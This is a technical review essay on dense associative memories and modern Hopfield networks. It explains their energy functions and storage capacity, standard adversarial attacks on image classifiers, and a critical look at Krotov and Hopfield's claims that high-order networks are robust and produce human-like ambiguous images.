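# Adversarial robustness claims for dense associative memories and modern Hopfield networks

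## Associative memories, adversarial examples and the ways an attack can fail

An associative memory is a neural network that recovers a whole stored pattern from a damaged or partial copy. The best-known design is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Dense associative memories, also called modern Hopfield networks, are a later family whose energy function depends more steeply on how well the network's state matches a memory. The extra steepness lets them store many more patterns, and it may also help them resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, reported this resistance in networks with steep energy functions trained on handwritten digits.

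"Robust" has different meanings in the physics of memory and the security of image classifiers, and readers of the 2017 result can easily confuse the two.

### The 1982 network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described $N$ simple units, or neurons, each with two possible states. Hopfield wrote the states as 0 and 1. Later accounts such as Dehghani's *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) mostly use −1 and +1, because the algebra comes out cleaner. Suppose the network has to store $p$ patterns, $\xi^1,\dots,\xi^p$, each a list of $N$ values of ±1. The connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ then has the strength

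$$J_{ij}=\frac{\xi_i^1\xi_j^1+\xi_i^2\xi_j^2+\dots+\xi_i^p\xi_j^p}{N},$$

and no neuron connects to itself.

Two neurons that take the same value in most of the patterns get a positive connection, and two that usually differ get a negative one. All the patterns share the same connections, so no single connection holds a readable piece of any of them.

To recall something, one puts the network in a starting state $s$ and updates one neuron at a time. The neuron's input is $h_i=\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}s_j$, and its new state is the sign of that sum. This goes on until no neuron changes. It isn't obvious that the process must ever stop, since each change alters the input to all the other neurons. Hopfield's argument runs through an energy,

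$$E(s)=-\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j .$$

Flipping neuron $i$ changes the energy by $2s_ih_i$. A neuron flips only when its state and its input have opposite signs, so each flip lowers the energy, and a network with finitely many states cannot keep lowering its energy forever. Dehghani explains the proof's limits. It requires connections of equal strength in both directions and updates one neuron at a time (if all the neurons update together, the network can alternate between two states indefinitely). It also guarantees only a local minimum of the energy, which may not be the intended memory.

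The same energy has a second form that matters more for what came later. Define the overlap between the state and pattern $\mu$ as $m^\mu=\frac1N\sum_i\xi_i^\mu s_i$, which is 1 when the two are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Then, up to a constant,

$$E(s)=-\frac N2\sum_{\mu=1}^{p}(m^\mu)^2 .$$

Energy is low when the state has a large squared overlap with one or more memories. Dense associative memories keep the sum over memories but replace the square with a steeper function.

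A memory's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the network settles on that memory. In a simulation by Dehghani with 400 neurons and 18 random patterns, the network fully recovered one pattern from a copy with 28% of its bits flipped. Hopfield had used a smaller network, with 30 neurons and five patterns. It reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time when the starting state differed from that memory in five bits or fewer, and about 20% of the time when it differed in twelve.

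From random starting states, about 85% of Hopfield's trials finished in an assigned memory or its exact inverse, which is also stable because the rule is symmetric. About 10% finished in stable states with no obvious meaning. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) traces such spurious states to the nearly linear update. A neuron's input is roughly $\sum_\mu\xi_i^\mu m^\mu$, so each memory pushes the neuron towards its own value in proportion to its overlap with the current state. Several half-matching memories can therefore hold the network in a blend. For instance, if each neuron takes the majority value of three random patterns, the resulting state has an overlap of about ½ with each pattern and can be stable.

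Storing more patterns makes this worse. When the network sits exactly on one memory, that memory contributes 1 to the input in the right direction, and the others add noise with a variance of about $p/N$. Hopfield's simulations suggested that recall becomes poor at about $0.15N$ patterns. In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to calculate a limit of $0.138N$, the source of the usual figure of 0.14 patterns per neuron. Just below this limit, the network still settles near a stored pattern, with about 1.5% of the bits wrong. Perfect recall is possible only below about $N/(2\ln N)$ patterns. For a thousand neurons, that is roughly 72 patterns instead of 138.

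These figures are for random patterns in very large networks. Images of handwritten digits resemble one another, and the classical network handles correlated patterns poorly because a state that matches one pattern also matches similar ones.

### Adversarial examples

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines an adversarial example as an input with a small but deliberately worst-case perturbation that leads a model to a confident wrong answer. Researchers were fooling spam filters with edited e-mails in 2004, before the current interest in deep networks, according to *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020).

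What counts as small depends on the measure. For a perturbation $\delta$ with one entry per pixel, the two common choices are

$$\|\delta\|_2=\Big(\sum_i\delta_i^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| .$$

The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The two can give very different sizes for the same change. Images in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1 but an L2 size of 2.8. Changing a single pixel by 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms. The size also depends on the pixel scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 1, while Krotov and Hopfield used −1 to +1, so the same number on the second scale is half as large a change to the picture.

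An attacker's budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest perturbation allowed. It should be small enough that a person would still give the image the same label, because a classifier that answers "8" after someone has redrawn a 3 as an 8 is correct. Robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack can find errors that the first one missed.

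The simplest attack that uses gradients is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. With $L$ the loss (the network's error on the true label $y$), it takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(x,y)\big).$$

Each pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. This does so much damage because the small changes add up. In a sum of 784 pixels with weights of ±1, for example, a perturbation that matches the sign of every weight shifts the sum by $784\varepsilon$. Random perturbations of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift it by about $28\varepsilon$.

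The experiments support the arithmetic. At $\varepsilon=0.25$ on MNIST, FGSM made a shallow classifier misclassify 99.9% of images and a stronger "maxout" network misclassify 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues then retrained the stronger network on digits with random noise of the same maximum size. It still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial images, depending on the kind of noise. Training on FGSM images lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

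One step is crude when the loss curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(x^t,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns the nearest image within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. That is reasonable evidence for the networks they tested, though it says little about a network whose gradients have gone flat.

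Both methods also have L2 versions. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes one that divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, so each pixel changes in proportion to its influence. Krotov and Hopfield altered their images in a similar way, over many small steps.

### What the attacker knows

All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the target's weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs the same methods on a different network, often one trained on the same data, and tries the resulting adversarial examples on the target. This works surprisingly often, but it is usually the weaker test. Mądry and colleagues' best MNIST network kept 89% accuracy under their strongest white-box attacks and more than 95% under transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour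 photographs, the figures were 46% and 64%, so the transfer results alone would have made that network look much more robust than it was.

Images made to attack one network sometimes fool a second network more often than images made on the second network itself. FGSM images made on Goodfellow and colleagues' ordinary network fooled their adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, compared with 17.9% for images made on the trained network. An attacker with full access could also have used the transferred images, so the white-box figure understates the worst case. The gap is small, but comparing the two rates is an easy check that will be useful again later.

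A decision-based attack uses only the network's output label, not its gradients or confidence scores. The attacker typically starts from an image that already gets the wrong label and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. This takes many queries, but flat gradients don't prevent it from working.

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, so the measured accuracy is higher than the true robust accuracy.

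An attack can fail for several reasons, and the survival rate looks the same for all of them. There may be no adversarial example within the budget, which is the only case that counts as robustness. Otherwise, the gradient may have been uninformative, the attacker may have stopped too early, or the images may have exploited quirks of another network that the target doesn't share.

### Three properties that share a name

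An associative memory can recover a stored pattern from a copy corrupted by random noise. Hopfield's simulations measured this ability, and the classical network does it very well. McEliece, Posner, Rodemich and Venkatesh proved in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) that a network storing few enough patterns will usually correct random errors in any fraction of the bits below half.

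Worst-case corruption is much harder to recover from, because an opponent who knows the connections picks which bits to flip. Komlos and Paturi (1988), in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model*, defined the radius of attraction as the largest fraction of bits such that the network repairs *every* corruption up to that size. For fewer than $N/(4\ln N)$ random patterns, they proved a radius of at least 0.024, or 2.4% of the bits. The true radius may be larger, but they showed that it stays small even when the network stores very few patterns.

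The gap comes from the same arithmetic as FGSM. In a network of a thousand neurons storing 25 patterns, a typical connection has a strength of about 0.005, so flipping one bit shifts another neuron's input by about 0.01. The correct input is about 1, so roughly a hundred well-chosen flips can reverse its sign, while a hundred random flips lower it by only a fifth on average. Later updates may repair the neurons that go wrong, but the network no longer reliably recovers in a single step.

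Simulation is of little help with the worst case, as Komlos and Paturi pointed out, because there are too many error patterns to try. With a thousand neurons, there are about $10^{48}$ ways to flip 24 bits. A network could pass a million random trials and still fail on a pattern that wasn't tried.

Correct classification under worst-case perturbation is different again. The input is now a new image that the network has never stored, and the test is whether the network still labels it correctly after the perturbation. Wide basins around the stored images don't guarantee this for every image a user might present. A memory might hold one image of a 4 and one of a 9, each with a wide basin, and both could recover from heavy damage, even damage chosen by an opponent. But a sloppily written 4 might start right beside the border between the two basins, where a tiny perturbation would send it to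 the 9.

The 2017 claim is about classification. In Krotov and Hopfield's network, the 784 pixels stay fixed. Ten more neurons, one for each digit, start in the "off" state and update once, and the largest of the ten outputs gives the label. Because the network never repairs the image or settles into a basin of attraction, theorems about storage and recall are only indirectly relevant to the claim.

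## 2016: higher-order energies turn an associative memory into a digit classifier

The classifier in the 2017 experiments came from *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016), which treated labelling as a kind of recall. If each memory holds an image together with its label, an unlabelled image is an incomplete pattern, and the network only has to fill in the label. The obstacle was capacity, because a classical Hopfield network with one neuron per MNIST pixel can hold only about 108 random patterns, and people write the ten digits in far more ways than that.

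### A steeper energy

Krotov and Hopfield gave the steeper energy this form:

$$E(\sigma)=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}F_n\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i^\mu\sigma_i\Big),\qquad F_n(x)=\big(\max(0,x)\big)^n.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the state, $K$ is the number of memories, and the overlap is the inner product, which ranges from $-N$ to $N$. The integer $n$ is the interaction order. Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues show in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017) that the update is exactly the classical one when $F(x)=x^2$. The rectified version of $F$ is zero for negative overlaps, so the inverse of a memory no longer counts as a match.

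The network updates a neuron by computing the energy once with the neuron at +1 and once at −1, with everything else fixed, and keeping the state with the lower energy. The energy therefore never rises, so Hopfield's argument that the process must stop still holds.

The gain in capacity comes from a race between signal and noise. Suppose the network sits exactly on one of $K$ random memories, the energy uses plain powers, and one neuron flips. The overlap with the correct memory drops from $N$ to $N-2$, which raises the energy by

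$$N^n-(N-2)^n\approx 2nN^{n-1}.$$

This is the signal that holds the neuron in place. The other memories have overlaps of only about $\sqrt N$, with random signs. The flip changes each of their terms by something like $2nN^{(n-1)/2}$, up or down, and $K$ such changes mostly cancel, leaving a total about $\sqrt K$ times as large as one of them. The full calculation gives

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{N^{n-1}}{K\,(2n-3)!!}},$$

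where $(2n-3)!!$ is the product of the odd numbers up to $2n-3$. Each extra power multiplies the signal by about $N$ but the noise from a typical wrong memory by only about $\sqrt N$. For a fixed error rate per neuron, $K$ can therefore grow as $N^{n-1}$.

Perfect recall of a whole pattern is a stricter demand, because none of the $N$ neurons may fail. Dehghani traces the extra logarithm in the error-free limit to this:

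$$K_{\max}\approx\frac{N^{n-1}}{2\,(2n-3)!!\,\ln N}.$$

At $n=2$ the formula reduces to the classical $N/(2\ln N)$. For 100 neurons, it allows about 11 memories at $n=2$, 360 at $n=3$ and 7,240 at $n=4$. Krotov and Hopfield checked the formula by loading 2,000 random memories into a 100-neuron network and running it from 10,000 random starting states. Recall failed at $n=2$ and $n=3$. At $n=4$ most runs ended in perfect recovery, and at $n=5$ and above every run ended on a stored memory.

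Physicists had already found this scaling for similar models in the late 1980s. Demircigil and colleagues later proved the error-free figure, but they used a closely related network because the exact 2016 update produces extra terms that complicate a proof. All of these results assume random patterns.

The logical function XOR, which outputs +1 when exactly one of its two inputs is +1 and −1 otherwise, shows how the extra steepness helps with filling in labels. Krotov and Hopfield stored the four rows of its truth table as memories in a network of three neurons, two for the inputs and one for the output. For the inputs (+1, +1), the correct output is −1. With that output, the overlaps with the four memories are 3, −1, −1 and −1. With the wrong output, they are 1, 1, 1 and −3. The squares add up to 12 in both cases, so at $n=2$ the two outputs have the same energy. The cubes add up to 24 for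 the correct output and −24 for the wrong one, so at $n=3$ the network chooses the correct output.

### One update per class

The MNIST classifier works the same way on a larger scale, with 784 pixel neurons and ten class neurons. Each of its 2,000 memory vectors has a pixel part, $\xi_i^\mu$, and a class part, $\xi_\alpha^\mu$.

The pixel neurons hold the values of an image $v$, and the class neurons start at −1, the "off" state. For each class $\alpha$ in turn, one works out how much the energy would fall if that class neuron switched on while the other nine stayed off. Let $o^\mu=\sum_i\xi_i^\mu v_i$ be the overlap between the image and the pixel part of memory $\mu$, and let $r_\alpha^\mu$ be the sum of that memory's other nine class entries. The output for class $\alpha$ is

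$$Y_\alpha=\tanh\Big[\beta\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\Big(F_n(o^\mu-r_\alpha^\mu+\xi_\alpha^\mu)-F_n(o^\mu-r_\alpha^\mu-\xi_\alpha^\mu)\Big)\Big].$$

A memory that matches the image well raises a class's output if its entry for that class is near +1 and lowers it if the entry is near −1. The class with the largest output becomes the label.

The tanh replaces the sign function of the ordinary update. It gives graded outputs between −1 and +1 and has a derivative, which training needs. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets its steepness. Since tanh always increases and $\beta$ is the same for every class, neither changes which output is largest, except through rounding. Both affect how close the outputs come to ±1 and how strongly the outputs respond to a small change in the image.

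Krotov and Hopfield argued that when $\beta$ and $n$ are very large, this single update usually gives the same result as full recurrent recall, because the image starts close to a stored prototype and only the label is missing. On that view, the capacity calculation explains why the classifier should work. But the calculation assumes random patterns, and handwritten digits are far from random, so it motivates the classifier more than it guarantees that it will work.

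### The same network as a feedforward network

The ten class entries contribute very little to an overlap that also sums over 784 pixels. Suppose the class neurons start at a small value $-\varepsilon$ instead of −1. A first-order expansion then gives

$$F_n(o^\mu+\varepsilon\xi_\alpha^\mu)-F_n(o^\mu-\varepsilon\xi_\alpha^\mu)\approx 2\varepsilon\,\xi_\alpha^\mu F_n'(o^\mu),$$

and the choice $\beta=1/(2\varepsilon)$ leaves

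$$Y_\alpha\approx\tanh\Big[\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\xi_\alpha^\mu\,f(o^\mu)\Big],\qquad f=F_n'.$$

This is an ordinary feedforward network with one hidden layer. Each memory is a hidden unit, with its pixel part as the incoming weights and its class part as the outgoing weights. The activation function $f$, which turns a hidden unit's input into its output, is the derivative of the energy function. In *Improved Robustness and Hyperparameter Selection in the Dense Associative Memory*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024) retrained the classifier with the small terms that this approximation drops, and judged that their effect was probably negligible.

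At $n=2$, the activation is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones. Up to a factor of 2, this is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard activation in deep learning. For positive inputs, the activation is quadratic at $n=3$ and a 29th power at $n=30$. The low-order networks in the robustness experiments are therefore shallow ReLU networks, and the high-order ones have the same architecture with a different activation function. Neither resembles the deep convolutional networks attacked in most work on adversarial images.

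### Training

Although the model is called a memory, nobody stores the training images in it. The memory vectors start as random numbers, and backpropagation adjusts both their pixel parts and their class parts, keeping every entry between −1 and +1. It minimises the cost

$$C=\sum_{\text{images}}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{10}(Y_\alpha-t_\alpha)^{2m},$$

where the target $t_\alpha$ is +1 for the correct digit and −1 for the other nine.

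With $m=1$ this is the usual squared error. A larger $m$ concentrates training on the worst mistakes. An output just on the wrong side of zero, with an error of 1.1, contributes 1.21 to the loss at $m=1$ and about 300 at $m=30$. An output just on the right side, with an error of 0.9, contributes 0.81 at $m=1$ and 0.002 at $m=30$. Krotov and Hopfield wanted this emphasis because it moves the decision boundary away from examples that the network barely gets right. They used $m$ between 2 and 4 for small $n$, and found that values of about 30 worked better for orders 20 and 30.

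That complicates any comparison between orders. A network trained this way at $n=30$ differs from one at $n=2$ in both its energy and its cost function, and a cost function that pushes the boundary away from training images might affect robustness by itself. High orders don't always need a high $m$, though. McAlister and colleagues kept $m=1$ when they trained networks of many orders to recall random patterns.

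Krotov and Hopfield also made the inverse temperature depend on the order, setting $\beta=1/T^n$. Since $F_n$ is a power, this has the same effect as dividing every overlap by $T$ before applying $F_n$, so $T$ is a threshold measured in pixels of overlap. For large $n$, they held $T$ fixed at a value between 500 and 700. For small $n$, they started it between 250 and 400 and lowered it to between 30 and 100 over the first 200 passes through the data.

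At high order, the threshold is sharp. With a 30th-power activation and $T=600$, a memory with an overlap of 500 contributes about 0.004 to the input of the tanh. An overlap of 600 contributes 1, and an overlap of 700 contributes about 100, which makes the tanh equal 1 to machine precision.

The powers can also overflow single-precision arithmetic, which has a limit of around $10^{38}$. The largest possible pixel overlap, 784, raised to the 30th power is about $10^{87}$. McAlister and colleagues avoided this by dividing the overlap by the number of neurons and moving $\beta$ inside the power. They proved that neither step changes how the network behaves, as long as one rescales $\beta$ to match. With these changes, the best value of $\beta$ in their MNIST runs with 256 memories stayed near 1 instead of depending on the scale of the data.

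Accuracy on clean images hardly depends on the order $n$. In 2017, Krotov and Hopfield reported test errors of 1.51% at $n=2$, 1.44% at $n=3$, 1.61% at $n=20$ and 1.80% at $n=30$. The best published result for standard networks trained with backpropagation alone was 1.6%. In the 2016 experiments, networks of order 3 first got below 2% error after 158 to 262 passes through the data, slightly faster than networks of order 2, which took 179 to 312.

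### From features to prototypes

The network reaches its answers very differently at low and high $n$, even though its accuracy is similar. Suppose ten memories each have an overlap of 0.5 with an image, as a fraction of the maximum, and favour class A, while one memory has an overlap of 0.6 and favours class B. At $n=2$, the energy terms for A sum to $10\times0.5^2=2.5$ and the single term for B is $0.6^2=0.36$, so A wins. At $n=30$, the sums are about $9\times10^{-9}$ for A and $2\times10^{-7}$ for B, so B wins by a factor of more than 20.

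The crossover comes near $n=13$, where $(0.6/0.5)^n=10$. The feedforward form uses a power one lower, so its crossover comes one order later. Many mediocre matches can outweigh one good match until $n$ passes the crossover, after which the best match determines the result.

Krotov and Hopfield called the two extremes feature matching and prototypes, after two theories of how people recognise objects. In the feature regime, a trained network's memories look like patterns of strokes that could help identify several digits. At $n=20$ many are recognisable digits, and at $n=30$ most are whole digits or large parts of digits.

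They backed up the pictures with two counts. The first was the number of classes each memory supports, where a memory supports a class if its entry for that class is close to +1. At low order most memories support three to five digits, while at $n=30$ more than 40% support exactly one. The shift is clear but incomplete, since up to 60% of memories at $n=30$ still don't fit the simplest idea of a prototype.

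For the second count, they found the memory that contributed most to the decision on each test image, then looked for others that contributed at least 90% as much. At $n=30$, more than 8,000 of the 10,000 images had no other memory above that threshold. This is partly a result of the steepness. To reach the threshold at $n=2$, a memory needs an overlap within about 10% of the top memory's, but at $n=30$ it needs one within about 0.4%. The same set of memories would therefore produce fewer above the threshold at a higher order, even if training had left them unchanged. The count is good evidence that one memory usually determines the label, but weaker evidence about what the memories have learned.

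### What the prototypes are made of

In 2017 Krotov and Hopfield described a prototype as "a constructed representation", as opposed to a copy of one training image. The learned digits at $n=20$ have margins of near-zero values around the strokes, where some people's handwriting is thicker than others', so those pixels have almost no effect on the match. No single training image contains such a margin. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) write in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* that, in associative memories generally, the memories that a learning algorithm such as backpropagation produces do not usually correspond to individual training examples.

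A prototype may be closer to a copy of a particular training image when the network has few examples to average over. In *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of classifier on only 200 digits, with 100 memories, and expressed each memory as a weighted sum of the training images. At low order, a memory was a mixture of many images of different digits, with small positive and negative weights. At high order and high temperature, a handful of images of one digit made up nearly all of it.

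Boukacem and colleagues found that the change from features to prototypes depends on the temperature $T$ as well as the order $n$, and that too high a temperature destroys classes. At $n=25$, prototypes of some digits, starting with 0 and 2, began to disappear once $T$ rose above roughly 670 pixels, and above 784 only the digit 1 was left. Krotov and Hopfield's temperature range for high orders, 500 to 700, extends just past the point where prototypes begin to disappear.

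As prototypes formed at $n=3$, Boukacem and colleagues saw the memories spread across most of the digits at about the same time. At $n=30$, all the memories first became nearly identical and looked like a 1. They then split into groups, with 4s appearing around the thousandth pass through the data and other digits later. The memories that would become 3s and 5s were indistinguishable until about pass 1,800.

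Thériault and Tantari (2025), in *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*, offer an explanation derived for a related model with an exponential energy. Duplicating some of a trained network's memories produces a larger network at a stationary point of the loss. They proved that when $\beta$ is large enough, this point is a saddle, so the loss can still fall in some direction. Identical memories are therefore unstable, and a slight difference between two of them grows until they represent different things.

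They also compared their trained network with a much simpler method that returns the class of the single most similar memory. The two gave the same answer for about 98% of MNIST test digits. Agreement was about 99% on the digits the network classified correctly but only about 70% on those it got wrong, so the combined influence of several memories seems to matter mostly in the hard cases.

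## 2017–2018: the claim that the network's adversarial images look ambiguous to people

Clean accuracy is nearly the same at every interaction order, so it can't show whether a high-order network classifies digits more as people do. To test this, Krotov and Hopfield used MNIST networks of orders 2, 3, 20 and 30. For each network, they used gradients to make images that it confidently assigns to one class and images that it scores equally for two classes.

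### From noise to digits

The first experiment searched for rubbish images, which a network assigns to a class with confidence though people see nothing of that class in them. Each image starts as faint Gaussian noise. For a chosen digit $\alpha$, let $C^{\alpha}$ be the training cost of this one image with $\alpha$ as its correct label. The network's weights stay fixed while the pixels move downhill on that cost in steps of length $\varepsilon$:

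$$v\;\to\;v-\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_v C^{\alpha}}{\|\nabla_v C^{\alpha}\|_2}.$$

This continues until the image stabilizes. Dividing the gradient by its length leaves only its direction. This matters at high order, where the gradient on a noise image can be extremely small.

Each noise image yields ten final images, one for each digit. At orders 2 and 3, these images are speckle, and Krotov and Hopfield had to print labels beside them. At orders 20 and 30, they are plausible handwritten digits that people can recognize without labels.

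The networks were trained only to classify images. They had no information about which pixels were neighbours, since shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not have affected training. The smooth strokes must therefore come from the training digits, through the memory vectors.

### Images on the boundary

The second experiment starts from a real test digit and takes the two labels with the largest network outputs. It then changes the image in the same fixed-length steps, moving down the gradient of the loss for the second-ranked label. That loss falls while the loss for the top-ranked label rises, and the image at the step where the two losses cross is a boundary image.

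The costs for two classes $a$ and $b$ differ only in the terms for those two outputs, and they are equal exactly when $Y_a=Y_b$. A single step of the fast gradient sign method may stop short of this boundary or land well past it. Krotov and Hopfield wanted the exact crossing because they were asking whether an image halfway between two classes for the network also looks halfway between them to a person.

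The paper shows three examples for each network, each with the original digit, the boundary image and the image at the end of the path. At orders 2 and 3, the boundary image is the original digit with a little speckle that doesn't resemble the second digit. At order 30, the boundary image looks like two digits morphed together, or like the original with a "ghost" of the second digit laid over it. The paper reports that aiming at a digit other than the second choice made no qualitative difference.

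A visible ghost suggests that the order-30 network needed a larger change than the low-order ones. The data set may partly explain the size of the change, since *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found that changing a network's label takes much larger perturbations on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. But it can't explain a difference between orders, because all four networks used MNIST. A more serious problem is that Krotov and Hopfield gave no perturbation sizes for their boundary images. Their path to the boundary also may not be the shortest, so its length would give only an upper limit on the distance.

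Equal outputs can also come from different kinds of images. Both could be 0.9, as one might expect for a blend of two digits, or both could be −0.9, which would mean the network detects little of either digit.

### Why the gradients look like digits

The mechanism is easiest to see in the feedforward form of the network. Let $g_\alpha$ be the input to the tanh for class $\alpha$. Its gradient is

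$$\frac{\partial g_\alpha}{\partial v_i}=\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\xi_\alpha^\mu\,f'(o^\mu)\,\xi_i^\mu .$$

Viewed as a picture, this is a weighted sum of the memory vectors, with positive weights for memories that support $\alpha$ and negative weights for those that oppose it. The gradient of the full cost combines ten such sums, so it is also a weighted sum of memory vectors.

The weights depend on the order $n$, because for positive overlaps $f'$ is proportional to the overlap raised to the power $n-2$. At $n=2$ it is constant, so a memory that barely matches the image counts as much as one that matches well. If half of the 2,000 memories have a positive overlap with a noise image, about a thousand patterns of strokes are added together, and the result looks like speckle. At $n=30$ the power is 28, and a memory with an overlap of 0.6 gets 165 times the weight of one with an overlap of 0.5. The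 gradient is then roughly a picture of the few best-matching memories, most of which look like digits or large parts of digits. Each step towards a memory increases its overlap with the image, so its weight grows further and the noise turns into that prototype.

The finding that images are legible at high order is therefore nearly the same as the earlier finding that high-order memories look like digits. It doesn't show how much an image has to change before its label changes.

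A simplified case separates the two. Suppose that only two prototypes matter, $\xi^a$ and $\xi^b$, and that the label goes to whichever has the larger overlap with the image. If $\xi^a$ is ahead, the smallest L2 perturbation that produces a tie is

$$\delta=\frac{o^a-o^b}{\|\xi^a-\xi^b\|_2^2}\,\big(\xi^b-\xi^a\big).$$

The perturbation always has the shape of the second digit minus the first, and its size depends on how close the overlaps were to begin with. Suppose the prototypes have opposite values, +1 and −1, in 100 pixels and agree everywhere else. If the overlaps are 600 and 560, each of those pixels has to change by 0.2, a tenth of the full range, and a person might notice a faint trace of the change. If the overlaps are 600 and 596, a change of 0.02 is enough, and nobody would notice it. The second perturbation would look just like the first if it were magnified.

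Krotov and Hopfield tested only MNIST, and handwritten digits also suit this kind of matching unusually well. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) started from noise and made images that two classifiers label differently. One of their classifiers, a Gaussian kernel density estimator, scores each class by summing a function that falls off exponentially with the squared distance between the input and each training image. When all images have the same norm, this is equivalent to summing an exponential of the overlaps, so the classifier closely resembles a dense associative memory in the prototype regime. When they paired it with networks trained only to classify MNIST, the images were almost always recognisable as the digit that the kernel classifier assigned. On CIFAR-10, people mostly couldn't see the kernel classifier's class in the images.

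### What a test with people would require

The preprint's abstract states that high-order boundary images "look ambiguous to human subjects", but the paper reports no experiment with human subjects. The printed examples differ visibly between orders 2 and 30, but Krotov and Hopfield didn't explain how they chose them, and a dozen images can't show how often people would find the other 10,000 ambiguous.

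Experiments on other adversarial images show how much the results depend on the design. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people rubbish images that a network had labelled as everyday objects. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such images and chose between the network's label and a random one. In a later version with 48 labels to choose from, about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

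Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed those results in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). Participants had counted as agreeing with the network if they matched its label on as few as two of 48 images, a standard that about 45% of blindfolded participants would also have met. On average, people chose the network's label for 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance. In the paper's own experiments, people choosing from four labels agreed with the network 50% of the time when the three wrong labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when those labels shared visible features with the image, barely above the 25% expected by chance. On noise-like rubbish images made for an MNIST network, people did no better than guessing.

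The question put to people matters because someone asked whether a boundary image is a 4 or a 9 has already learned which two digits to look for. Golan and colleagues avoided this by asking 30 people to rate, for each of 820 images, how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present. People could give high ratings to several digits or to none, so a blend of two digits would get different ratings from a patch of speckle. Other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings imperfectly, but better than any of the nine classifiers did. The kernel classifier came second overall among the classifiers, but it did worse than the ordinary networks on unaltered digits.

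A test also needs a definition of "ambiguous" fixed in advance. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted an image as a success if at least 80% of the answers named either of the two intended digits and each digit got at least 10%. They collected answers from 246 people on nearly 20,000 images, made to lie near classifiers' boundaries while still looking like natural handwriting. For one standard convolutional network, the correlation between its uncertainty about an image and people's disagreement was only 0.08, so an image that divides a network's outputs evenly may still be clear to people. After the network was trained on people's answers, the correlation was 0.74.

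A fair test of Krotov and Hopfield's claim would draw test digits at random, make boundary images with networks of each order, and mix them with clean digits and simple pixel averages of two digits. The averages are a needed control because almost any blend of a 4 and a 9 will look ambiguous, whichever network made it. A sharper test would show people images from all along the path and record where their answers switch from the first digit to the second. If a high-order network's boundary matches people's, the switch should happen near the point where the two costs cross.

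The wording of the claim changed between versions. The preprint's abstract ends by suggesting that high-order dense associative memories are "closer to human visual perception" than networks with ReLUs. The abstract of the journal version, published in *Neural Computation* in 2018, ends by claiming only that these memories are more robust to adversarial and rubbish inputs than ReLU networks. The later claim fits the experiments better, since cross-classifying the images on other networks requires no human subjects. It still leaves open whether the legible images are themselves evidence of robustness.

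### Do legible perturbations imply robustness?

Researchers have studied this question for deep networks under the name "perceptually aligned gradients". Changing an image along the gradient towards a class mostly makes it grainy if the network is ordinary, but makes it resemble the class if the network was adversarially trained. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomized smoothing, a different defence that averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. This supports the claim that robust networks tend to have perceptually aligned gradients. Treating the 2017 images as evidence of robustness would require the converse, that networks with such gradients tend to be robust.

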